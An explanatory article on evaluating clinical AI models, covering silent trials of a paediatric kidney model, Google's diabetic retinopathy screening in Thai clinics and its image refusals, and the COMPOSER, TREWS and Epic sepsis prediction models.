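Some models' outputs can't be checked against a later outcome. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that searches medical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The system ran silently for three months in 2025 and processed 884 notes, and the researchers compared its answers with those of human reviewers. Its severity grade matched the reviewers' grade in 62% of notes.

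Even a recorded outcome can be misleading. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that whether a child has surgery depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. If the model found an obstruction that the surgeons overlooked, the child would have no operation and the trial would count the prediction as a false alarm. A trial scored against doctors' decisions therefore can't show that a model is better than the doctors. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a similar problem in intensive care, where staff may spot a deteriorating child and prevent the event that the model predicted, so ordinary care affects the error counts even in a silent trial.

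Researchers can notice that something is wrong before outcomes are known. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* uses statistical tests to compare a model's outputs on incoming patients with its outputs on earlier ones, in 14-day windows. In Toronto, flags on all 523 scans would have clearly signalled a problem before anyone knew which children would need surgery.

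The fourth step is to check subgroups. In the second kidney trial, the researchers grouped the children separately by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postal code. Sensitivity was at least 95% in every group for which they could calculate it. They say that specificity exceeded 50% in all groups, but their table gives 48% for children with swelling on the left. Many groups were tiny. The 100% sensitivity for girls is based on six obstructed scans, so it is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%. The 100% for children with swelling on both sides is based on one scan. A trial of this size can reveal a severe failure in a subgroup but can't rule out a moderate one.

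The researchers then choose the warning threshold. The kidney team had set its threshold in advance, aiming for 90% sensitivity, and got 99% in the second trial. A higher threshold might have reduced false alarms and still met the target. But a threshold chosen to suit one set of patients will look better on those patients than on later ones, so the team would need new data to test the higher threshold.

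The final step is to decide whether to proceed, repair the model or stop. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* gives this decision to the clinical team, and *DEPLOYR* recommends basing it on figures from the silent trial rather than from stored data. The team should set its criteria beforehand, as it would a stopping rule. A repaired model should go through a new silent trial, as the Toronto model did.

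### Common practice and the CANAIRI project

Most published silent trials are less thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers work published from 2015 to 2025. A search of three databases found 891 articles, of which 75 met the criteria for a silent trial. Those 75 differed widely in their name for the trial, its purpose and what they reported.

Nearly all of the trials reported technical measures such as AUROC and the share of warnings that were correct. Far fewer described how researchers checked the model's outputs against patients' actual condition in the clinic, and some checks were much more thorough than others. This is a serious gap, because an AUROC is only as reliable as the outcomes used to calculate it. The trials also paid relatively little attention to how people would use the system or what patients and staff thought of it. In Adelaide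 University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov adds that some of the measures were not clinically useful. The review covers only published trials, and hospitals may be less likely to publish those that went badly.

No formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet, but an international group called the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI) aims to write them. Melissa McCradden, an ethicist who moved from SickKids to Adelaide, leads the group. Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI* says the group will find out how silent trials are currently done, seek agreement among international experts and produce guidance for hospitals. CANAIRI prefers the term "translational trial" because it wants the trials to cover more than accuracy, including human factors, law, cost, environmental effects and public acceptance. McCradden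 and colleagues consider local fairness checks and patient engagement neglected uses of silent trials.

In the kidney study, getting a prediction took less than a minute on average. The researchers also gave families a questionnaire after clinic visits. Of the 44 people who replied, 68% supported the use of AI in their care, and some of the others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor. The sample was small and the researchers had not validated the questionnaire, but they learned from the answers what to explain before a live pilot.

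McCradden calls the silent trial at SickKids the "algorithm graveyard", and would like such trials to become mandatory. The evidence from Toronto supports her, since a fairly cheap test stopped a useless model from reaching patients. But she is also an author of the kidney study, the intensive care plan and the review, so much of the case for silent trials comes from one group of researchers. A requirement would do little good without a minimum standard, because a hospital could run a model for a month, calculate an AUROC from unreliable outcomes and declare that it had complied. Any standard should put checks against real outcomes ahead of the wider subjects on CANAIRI's list.

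### Responses to wrong outputs

The doctors never saw the model's output, so the second kidney trial could not show how they would have responded to its roughly 305 false alarms. No child would have been worse off if the doctors had ignored them, but some children would have been given a catheter and a radioactive tracer unnecessarily if the doctors had acted on them.

One way to avoid this is to show the output to clinicians who are not treating the patient. In the intensive care plan, the evaluators are medical trainees who work in the unit but have no responsibility for patients while they take part. A trainee goes to the bedside, scans a code, and enters an estimate of the child's risk. The screen shows the model's estimate only after this. The trainee corrects it if necessary and types a reason. Tonekaboni and colleagues can then measure how much the prediction changed the trainee's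 mind without affecting the child's care.

This is only a partial answer, because the trainees are volunteers who know they are evaluating a model and don't have to decide on treatment. A clinician with six other patients and a ringing phone may be less critical of the model's output. Recording an estimate first also makes people think for themselves, and a hospital might drop that step in daily use.

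SickKids has planned a further study of the kidney model, between the silent trial and ordinary use. A copy of the registry record published by Syfrah (2026) gives a target of 322 children under two and a start date of August 2026. A clinician will first write a plan without the model, then see its prediction and decide whether to revise the plan. A senior clinician, who will not know whether the plan has changed, will make the final decision. The researchers will count the revisions and measure how often the first clinician agrees with the senior one.

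The design limits but does not remove the danger from a wrong output. The senior clinician discusses the revised plan with the first clinician, so a bad prediction could still influence the decision through a colleague's opinion. The study is closer to a live pilot with a strong human override than to a silent trial. If the model performs as it did in 2022, it will probably miss only one or two of the obstructed kidneys among the 322 children, too few to show whether doctors catch such errors. To test that, researchers have to supply wrong advice on purpose, as in the experiments described later.

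### Warnings that only the researchers can see

If the hidden model gives a very high score to a child whose doctor has just decided to stop the scans, the researchers have information that might matter to the child and that the family doesn't know about. In the SickKids questionnaire, 34 of the 44 respondents said their top priority was knowing whether their child would need surgery, which is what the model predicts.

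The nearest comparison is with brain imaging research, where a scan taken for a study sometimes shows a possible tumour. Some ethicists have argued that researchers must look for and disclose such findings under the duty of easy rescue, the duty to save someone from serious harm when doing so requires little sacrifice. *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* rejects this argument because the rescue is often not easy. Checking for false positives takes a lot of work, a false positive burdens the participant, and even a correct finding may not lead to any benefit.

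These objections are stronger for an untested model. If the SickKids researchers had passed on every warning in the first trial, they would have raised 387 false alarms without helping the clinicians tell which children needed surgery. The children were also already under the care of doctors who had the same ultrasound images, whereas someone who has a brain scan only for research may have no doctor looking at it.

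But this defence weakens as evidence accumulates. By the end of the second trial, the researchers had good reason to think that one flag in five was correct. For a condition that progresses slowly, they could reasonably finish the analysis before starting a live pilot, but in intensive care a child might die within hours of a warning. In *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research*, Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues (2020) raise the same problem for studies that collect data passively through mobile devices, and include monitoring for adverse events and intervening among the duties at issue.

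Researchers could wait to calculate the scores until the doctors had made their decisions, so that nobody would have a warning in time to act on it. This is defensible while a model is unproven, but it gives up part of the test of the live feed. Once the model has a good record, critics could fairly call the delay deliberate ignorance.

For fast and dangerous conditions, it would be better for a doctor outside the treating team to review the most extreme scores. The doctor would check the patient's ordinary records and call the ward only if they gave cause for concern. This follows the advice in *Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging* that qualified medical staff should confirm a finding before anyone tells the participant. It also avoids leaving the judgement to data scientists, who, as *A Just Standard* points out, are very unlikely to have the expertise. The calls would affect some outcomes,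 so the researchers would have to analyse those patients separately, but there should be few of them if the threshold is high.

*Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging* also recommends asking participants in advance whether they want to be told about incidental findings. Both SickKids studies went ahead without individual consent, so participants were not asked. The ethics board waived consent for the intensive care study partly because it would not alter anyone's treatment, but a call to the ward might do so. Researchers who want to be able to make such calls therefore need to include them in the plan that the board approves, along with the score that triggers a review and the name of the doctor who will carry it out.

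## Eye screening in Thai clinics: refusing images of poor quality

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if it is not found early. Google built a model that detects it in photographs of the retina, and began testing the model in Thai clinics in December 2018. These were live pilots, unlike the silent trials in Toronto, because patients received the model's result during their visit.

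Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Before the trials, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that nurses emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and usually got an answer one or two weeks later. Most nurses felt able to tell whether an eye was diseased, but not how severe the disease was.

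Two studies ran at the same time. Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics over eight months. Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening*, measured the model's accuracy at nine primary care sites.

### How the check works

The model has an input check for image quality, which works as follows:

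1. A nurse photographs the retina with a special camera.
2. The clinic uploads the image to the cloud.
3. The software grades the quality of the image.
4. If the quality is good enough, the model looks for signs of disease, and the nurse receives a result and a recommendation on referral.
5. If the quality is too low, the nurse receives no diagnosis. She can take the photograph again or refer the patient to a specialist.

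The system checks image quality because a blurred or dark photograph can hide damaged blood vessels, and the model might then classify the eye as healthy. Refusing such an image is a simple form of abstention. The San Diego sepsis model in the next section also abstains, on unfamiliar patient records. The fallback is a specialist who can examine the eye directly, which seems like a good safe state.

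### Refusals in the early clinics

The model refused more than a fifth of the images, MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) puts the share refused in Thailand at 8% to 39%, a range that probably reflects differences between clinics.

The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The cameras also had technical problems. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking a refused image or editing it on a computer. Retaking an image may help if the patient blinked, but not if the room is badly lit. Editing is riskier, because brightening a dark image may get it past the check without restoring the detail the model needs.

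The internet connection added delays. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds. With one photograph per eye, uploading took two to three minutes per patient before any retakes, so a clinic uploading one image at a time could screen at most 20 to 30 patients an hour. One nurse told the researchers that her clinic had screened only 10 patients in two hours, while people had been waiting since 6 a.m.

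When the system refused an image, staff told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Most Thai patients with diabetes live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work, so the trip could mean losing a day's pay and finding someone with a car. The nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought the refused image showed a healthy eye.

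### What refusals mean for 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 patients come for screening and 100 of them have sight-threatening disease. The clinic refers everyone whose image the model refuses. For the other patients, the model has the sensitivity of 91.4% and specificity of 95.4% that Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues measured. For simplicity, the disease is equally common among refused and accepted patients.

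| Patients refused | Referred because of a poor image | Referred because the model found disease | All referrals | Share due to poor images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80 | 122 | 202 | 40% |
| 20% | 200 | 106 | 306 | 65% |
| 39% | 390 | 81 | 471 | 83% |

At a refusal rate of 20%, the clinic sends 200 of every 1,000 patients to a specialist because the model refused their images, almost twice as many as it refers because of a diagnosis. The number may be higher, because the published rate counts images and most patients have both eyes photographed. If one refused image is enough for a referral, and refusals in the two eyes are unrelated, 360 patients would be referred for this reason. A dark room tends to spoil both photographs, so the real figure would probably be between 200 and 360.

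The specialists would struggle to see so many people. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or about 2.7 million. If a fifth of them needed an appointment because of a poor photograph, that would be 540,000 appointments, or 360 for each of the country's 1,500 ophthalmologists. Patients with serious disease would have to wait behind people referred only because of a poor photograph.

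### What a poor image can hide

The nurses were probably right that many of the refused patients were healthy, but some would not have been. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first screening photographs were unreadable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% still had unreadable images. They were older than the people with readable images, averaging 72 years old.

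Some photographs are poor because of the patient's eye, not the room. A cataract, for example, clouds the lens and blurs the picture. According to *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, clinics usually refer people with unreadable images because half of them have a significant eye problem. A patient with a cataract needs a specialist even if the retina is healthy, but one photographed under a bright window only needs another photograph in a darker room. The model's refusal does not distinguish between these cases, so a pilot should record the reason for each refusal.

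Human readers also disagree about which images are usable. In the same study, the share they called unreadable ranged from 3% to 27%. A model applies the same threshold every time, but this helps only if the threshold is set correctly.

### Too strict or too lenient

A strict quality threshold reduces the risk that the model will miss disease in a bad image, but it sends more patients to a specialist unnecessarily. It is safer only if the patients actually go.

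Many patients referred because of an unclear photograph do not attend their referral appointment. Ruamviboonsuk, Thongthong and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of an Integrated System of Artificial Intelligence and Referral Tracking*, compared AI screening with manual screening in 1,454 Thai patients, with the method changing from week to week. Among patients screened manually, 71% of those referred because of an unclear photograph attended, as did 73% of those referred for disease. After AI screening, 89% of those referred for disease attended. The AI group also had an integrated system for tracking referrals, so the model may not account for all of the difference.

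These figures allow a rough estimate of what a strict threshold achieves. Of the 200 refused patients in the example, 20 would have serious disease. If 71% attended, about 14 of the 20 would see a specialist. Suppose instead that the model had read the poor images, catching 70% of the disease and wrongly flagging 10% of the healthy eyes. It would have referred 32 people, 14 of them with disease, and at 89% attendance 12 or 13 of those 14 would have seen a specialist. The strict threshold would therefore refer 168 more people to get one or two more patients with serious disease to a specialist.

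The 70% and 10% are invented, and changing them can change the result substantially. If the model caught only 40% of the disease in poor images, about seven of the 20 would reach a specialist, and the strict threshold would be twice as good. The right threshold depends on how accurate the model is on the images it refuses. A pilot can measure this by running the model silently on those images and comparing its output with what the specialists find.

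Refusing images can also make a model look better than it is. If researchers calculate sensitivity only on accepted images, refusing more of the difficult ones can raise it. Researchers should therefore also report how many patients whose images were refused turned out to have the disease.

### A better fallback

The most useful remedy in Thailand was to change what happened after the system refused an image, while keeping the same quality threshold. After seeing what happened in the clinics, the researchers amended the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed refused images alongside the patient's medical records before anyone made a referral. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, says this helped ensure that referrals were necessary, and spared patients travel, missed work and worry.

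Sending refused images to a specialist works because an image too poor for the model may still be good enough for a person who knows the clinic's camera and can read the patient's history. Patients don't have to travel for the review, and specialists need much less time to review 200 photographs than to examine 200 people. However, the patient still goes home without an answer, as under the old system, and the clinic has to reach anyone who turns out to need treatment.

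The team also considered letting nurses judge borderline cases themselves, and adjusting the model to handle imperfect images better. Training nurses would be cheap and quick. But many of them could not judge how severe the disease was, so letting them decide whether a photograph needs urgent review would be safer than letting them decide whether a patient can go home. An adjusted model would need new testing on poor images before anyone relied on it.

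### Specialist review of every image

As a second safeguard, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues had regional retina specialists review every image in the study, including those the model accepted. The study ran until March 2020 and included 7,651 patients. The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, unreadable images or poor eyesight.

A separate panel of retina specialists provided the reference standard for judging both the model and the reviewers. For sight-threatening disease, the results were:

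| | Model | Reviewing specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Share of positive results that were correct | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The 95% confidence intervals are 87% to 95% for the model's sensitivity and 94% to 97% for its specificity. These are wide for a study of this size and about what one would expect from 190 patients with the disease and 1,000 without it, which suggests that the panel graded only a sample. The study also excluded people whose eyes nobody could photograph, the patients for whom this kind of screening works worst.

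The reviewers could catch some of the model's mistakes, but how many depends on how often they made the same ones. Out of 100 patients with sight-threatening disease, the model would miss about nine and the reviewers about 15. The reviewers would catch about eight of the model's nine misses if their mistakes were unrelated to the model's, but they might catch none if both overlooked the same faint signs. The actual number is probably in between, since some cases are hard for everyone.

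The results also depend on who decides when the specialist and the AI system disagree. If the specialist always decides, the combined sensitivity is the specialist's 85%, and the review makes the screening worse at finding disease. If either can trigger a referral, the screening misses fewer patients, but more healthy people have to travel. Sending disagreements to a third reader is a sensible compromise.

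Specialist review also takes time, and patients had already received the model's result. If a specialist later finds disease that the model missed, someone has to contact a patient who has gone home believing their eyes are fine. In the attendance study, staff contacted patients when the specialist's reading differed from the model's. Specialist review cannot replace the quality check, because no reviewer can see disease that the photograph does not show.

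In their comment on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that the graders in Thailand's national programme are not retina specialists. The pilot used specialists, so it tested the model with a stronger safeguard than it might have in ordinary use. Keeping the specialists would preserve the safeguard but use up the time the model was supposed to save. Yuan and Lee also consider several expected benefits unproven, including better attendance and more consistent decisions about unreadable images.

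### Wider use and monitoring

Google's system is now in routine use in India, where the largest recent check on it was done. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 whom the system had screened. The system's sensitivity for severe or worse retinopathy was 97.0%, and its specificity was 96.4%. It had graded the cases it missed as moderate, which screening programmes normally refer anyway, so Brant and colleagues put the rate of clinically important misses at zero. Many of these researchers work for Google, and the others include doctors at its partner hospital, so an independent check would be welcome.

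Sampling is a practical alternative to reviewing every image. It required experts to grade fewer than one patient in 130, and it can reveal drift or a general loss of accuracy. But it doesn't help most of the patients whose disease the model misses, because nobody looks at their photographs again. Brant and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring for all automated systems after deployment, with published results. Clinics should also count refused images, since a failing camera could double their number without changing the accuracy on accepted ones.

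LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports on a separate study in which people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up. This strengthens the case for giving results on the spot, but it also makes refusals a bigger problem, because a patient whose image is refused doesn't get an immediate result.

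Google and its partner Perceptra plan to support about a million free screenings over ten years in communities with few resources in Thailand. If the early refusal rate of about a fifth still applied, some 20,000 people a year would leave without a result, and the programme would need enough specialists to review their photographs.

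## Sepsis warnings in San Diego: a model that can decline to predict

A nurse in a Thai clinic can usually see that a photograph is blurred, but gaps in a hospital record are harder to notice. A model can still calculate a risk of sepsis for a patient whose blood tests have not come back. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model built by researchers at the University of California San Diego (UCSD). COMPOSER first compares each record with past cases, and makes no prediction if the record is too unusual.

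They trained it on records from UCSD and tested it on other UCSD patients and on patients at Emory University Hospital in Georgia. The data covered 515,720 patients in emergency departments and intensive care units. COMPOSER makes a prediction every hour and is designed to warn 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect sepsis.

### From patient record to prediction

COMPOSER uses 34 vital signs and laboratory results, along with six other items such as age and time in hospital. Few patients have all of them. The software carries old results forward. It uses an average value for any test that hasn't been done, so a patient with hardly any tests can end up with a record full of unremarkable results. Shashikumar and colleagues point out that this may produce a low score for someone in the early stages of sepsis and give staff false confidence.

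COMPOSER has two safeguards against this. One gives results less weight as they age, at a rate the model learns separately for each measurement. Before training adjusts these rates, a day-old result has about 54% of the weight of a new one.

The other safeguard is abstention. A neural network condenses the record into a short list of numbers, and the software compares it with the lists for two sets of reference cases, one septic and one non-septic. If the record is similar enough to either set, the last part of the model calculates a risk score. Otherwise, COMPOSER marks the case as "indeterminate" for that hour. The cause may be missing data, a typing error or a kind of patient who was rare in the training data.

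A record that resembles both sets gets a score, though the score may be little better than a guess. The abstention step therefore handles unfamiliar input but not borderline cases, which need a different safeguard.

### Conformal prediction

COMPOSER uses conformal prediction to test whether a record is too unusual. The method starts with a nonconformity score, which measures how different one case is from the others. If the only data were body temperatures, the score could be the distance from the average. COMPOSER measures how closely the pattern of numbers in one record matches the pattern in each of the others (their cosine similarity), adds up the results and reverses the sign of the total, so a record with few close matches gets a high score.

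The score means little by itself, so the next step is to rank it against the scores of the reference cases. With n reference cases,

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as large as the new one) ÷ (n + 1).

The added ones count the new case itself. Suppose three of 99 reference cases are at least as unusual as the new patient. Then p = (1 + 3) ÷ (99 + 1) = 0.04, which puts the patient among the four most unusual cases out of 100. With a threshold of 0.05, the system makes no prediction. If five reference cases had been at least as unusual, p would have been 0.06 and the system would have made a prediction.

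COMPOSER runs this test against each reference set and withholds a score only if both p-values are 0.05 or less. A patient with p = 0.04 for the septic set and p = 0.30 for the non-septic set still gets a score. COMPOSER's formula leaves out the added 1s, so the example would give 3 ÷ 99, or about 0.03. This matters little with a large reference set but leads to more withheld scores with a small one.

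Conformal prediction is attractive because it limits how often the system refuses a familiar case. The limit depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the new case and the reference cases is equally likely. This would be true if they were all drawn at random from the same pool of patients. The new case would then be equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so its chance of being in the top five would be 5%. The system would therefore refuse at most 5% of familiar cases, regardless of how complicated the data were or which formula produced the scores.

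That 5% is an average over all the patients who might arrive. Suppose 50 of 1,000 familiar patients had unusual blood tests because of a kidney transplant. A system that declined to predict for those 50 and nobody else would have a refusal rate of exactly 5%, but it would be useless to transplant patients.

One remedy is to compare patients only with reference cases from their own group. This is the idea behind Mondrian conformal prediction, which *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* applies to the risk of death from sepsis. But each group needs enough cases. With 18 reference cases, the smallest possible p is 1 ÷ 19, or about 0.053. A system with a threshold of 0.05 would therefore make a prediction for every patient in that group, even though the smallest groups are often the ones with the least training data.

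The guarantee also doesn't limit how many unfamiliar cases the system will accept by mistake. The test can use only what is in the data, and the 2021 version of COMPOSER had no field for pregnancy or chemotherapy. It could flag a pregnant patient as unusual only if the pregnancy had changed her pulse, blood tests or other measurements.

### How often COMPOSER refused

Shashikumar and colleagues counted refusals in septic hours (the hours leading up to sepsis) separately from refusals in all other hours. The ranges cover the different patient groups they studied.

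| | Septic hours refused | Other hours refused |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 12.4% to 13.9% | 24.6% to 27.8% |
| Emergency department | 6.5% to 9.9% | 13.6% to 16.1% |

If exchangeability held, COMPOSER would refuse no more than about 5% of septic hours, because a septic record would fit the septic reference set at least 95% of the time. The actual rate exceeded 5% in every group, probably because the reference cases were not a random sample. The developers selected them partly for how complete the records were and how well the model classified them, and new patients' records are often messier. The 0.05 threshold therefore adjusts how strict COMPOSER is but does not guarantee a refusal rate, so a hospital has to measure that rate on its own patients.

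Most refusals were temporary because COMPOSER tries again every hour, and a missing blood test may have arrived in the meantime. In the typical group, only 1.1% of septic patients received no prediction during their septic hours. The others received at least one, but it may have come late. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

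Abstention is expected to reduce false alarms. On the Emory patients, COMPOSER produced 85.5% fewer false alarms per hour than a simpler neural network in intensive care, and 77.9% fewer in the emergency department. Shashikumar and colleagues attribute the reduction to the refusals, but the simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old results, which may explain some of the improvement.

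The intensive care figures are also hard to reconcile. The share of warnings that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%, although removing six out of seven false alarms at a similar sensitivity should have raised it much more. A better test would be to run COMPOSER on the same patients with and without abstention.

### Deaths before and after the warnings began

COMPOSER went live on 7 December 2022 in UCSD's two emergency departments, which see about 100,000 patients a year. Before the launch, the hospital ran a silent trial in which physicians reviewed the outputs as they appeared and the team adjusted the algorithm. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared patients before and after the launch.

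The warnings went to nurses, because an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and may not open the right record in time. When a nurse opened the record of a patient whose score was above the threshold, a message listed the main reasons for the score. The nurse could answer that no infection was suspected, that treatment or tests were under way, or that she would notify a doctor immediately. Each answer muted the warning for 8 or 12 hours.

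Nurses received about 235 warnings a month, or 1.65 per nurse. They said they would notify a doctor in more than half of the cases and closed the record without answering in only 5.9%. Responses changed little over the five months, so there was no sign of growing alert fatigue.

The study included 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 from the 705 days before the launch and 1,152 from the 145 days after it. Boussina and colleagues used a statistical model of the earlier period to estimate what would have happened without the warnings. The model accounted for age, other illnesses, COVID-19, the season and how busy the departments were.

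| | Before | Expected without warnings | Observed with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended treatment steps | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Received fluids on time | 54.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% |
| Moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

All differences between expected and observed figures were statistically significant except the one for intensive care. Mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), which corresponds to about 22 more survivors in five months.

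The estimated 17% relative reduction in deaths is large for a message on a screen, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. The recorded death rate fell by only 0.8 points. The rest of the effect comes from the estimate that deaths would otherwise have risen. This is plausible, since most of the later period was in winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse, but any error in the estimate is also an error in the result. The fall in deaths was significant at only one of the two hospitals. The share of patients who received antibiotics on time rose by less than two points, which seems small for such a large reduction in deaths, though fluids and other steps improved too.

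The warnings may also have changed who counted as having sepsis. The study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, so a doctor who treated a milder infection because of a warning could add a patient to the sepsis group. The departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the launch and 7.9 afterwards. Winter infections may explain the increase, and the typical severity of organ failure at onset was the same in both periods. But if some of the extra patients had milder disease, the death rate would have fallen even if the warnings had saved no lives.

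The design also can't show whether abstention helped. Both departments used COMPOSER, the on-screen message and the nurses' training as one package, with no comparison group from the same months. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* points out that before-and-after studies cannot separate the effect of an algorithm from other changes. To test abstention, researchers would need a second group in which COMPOSER made a prediction for every patient. Without abstention, the nurses might have received so many false alarms that they stopped responding, or they might have caught a few more cases of sepsis. Boussina and colleagues do not report how many predictions the live system refused to make.

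A hospital could test abstention directly by showing nurses the score in a randomly chosen half of the cases where COMPOSER declines to predict. A safer first step would be to calculate the scores in these cases without showing them to nurses, as a clinic could with refused eye photographs, and check whether abstaining withheld useful predictions.

### TREWS and the problem of confirmed alerts

Boussina and colleagues suggest that faster treatment may explain the fall in deaths. In one of their examples, an 80-year-old man would receive antibiotics 7.7 hours after arriving if the nurse said she would notify a doctor, and after 14.5 hours if she suspected no infection. But nurses are more likely to call a doctor about patients who look infected, and doctors would probably treat those patients sooner anyway.

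The same problem affects the evidence for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Clinicians confirm or dismiss each alert, so human override is part of the system's normal use. TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria at the 285-bed hospital described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*.

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS in 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

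However, nobody assigned the confirmations at random. Suppose 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and another 1,000 have a 20% risk and several illnesses that hide their sepsis. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the alerts for the first group and 40% for the second. Suppose also that confirming an alert does not affect survival.

| | Obvious sepsis | Hidden sepsis | Deaths | Mortality |
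|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert confirmed | 800 | 400 | 160 | 13.3% |
| Alert not confirmed | 200 | 600 | 140 | 17.5% |

Confirmed alerts appear to reduce mortality by 4.2 points even though they have no effect. Statistical adjustment can correct for this if the records show which patients were hard to diagnose, but they often don't. A slow response may also mean that the ward was crowded and all treatment was late. If clinicians instead confirm alerts fastest for the patients closest to death, the comparison will understate the benefit.

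Random assignment would avoid the problem, but it is rare in this field. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies measured the effects of warnings on care or patients. They were the COMPOSER study, the TREWS study and a randomised trial of another system at a hospital in Thailand. In the Thai trial, 68% of sepsis patients in the group with machine-learning alerts received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the other group. The review reports significant benefits for patients in two of the three studies. These appear to be COMPOSER and TREWS, which would mean the randomised trial found evidence of faster treatment but not of fewer deaths.

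Recent publications on TREWS add little new evidence about patients. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, cite a TREWS sensitivity of 71% for patients not already on antibiotics, with 16.7% of alerts correct. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) attributes much of TREWS's success to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it, but acknowledges that TREWS differs from other systems in too many ways to single out one cause.

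### Two versions of the Epic model

Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers tested it properly. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) ran the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its warnings were correct.

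The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise (University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Results also varied between hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues cite AUROCs for the first version from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

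The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could appear to predict sepsis when it was partly detecting the doctor's suspicion. The 2026 commentary reports that one performance figure fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before clinicians ordered a blood culture.

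The second version, released in 2022, performed better. In their 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. The new version's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

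At the University of Michigan, the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases with a specificity of 83%. The old version caught 33% in 2021 with the same specificity. The two studies defined and counted cases somewhat differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the model now catches nearly twice as many cases with a similar number of false alarms. Only 13% of the new version's warnings were correct, hardly more than before. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. The 2026 study did not measure whether either version saves lives.

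Epic recommends discarding scores from the first hour when there is no blood count, which is a cruder form of abstention. Hospitals can explain this rule easily and know exactly which patients it affects. But it discards some early scores that might have been useful, and it doesn't catch unusual records after the first hour, whereas COMPOSER checks every record at every hour.

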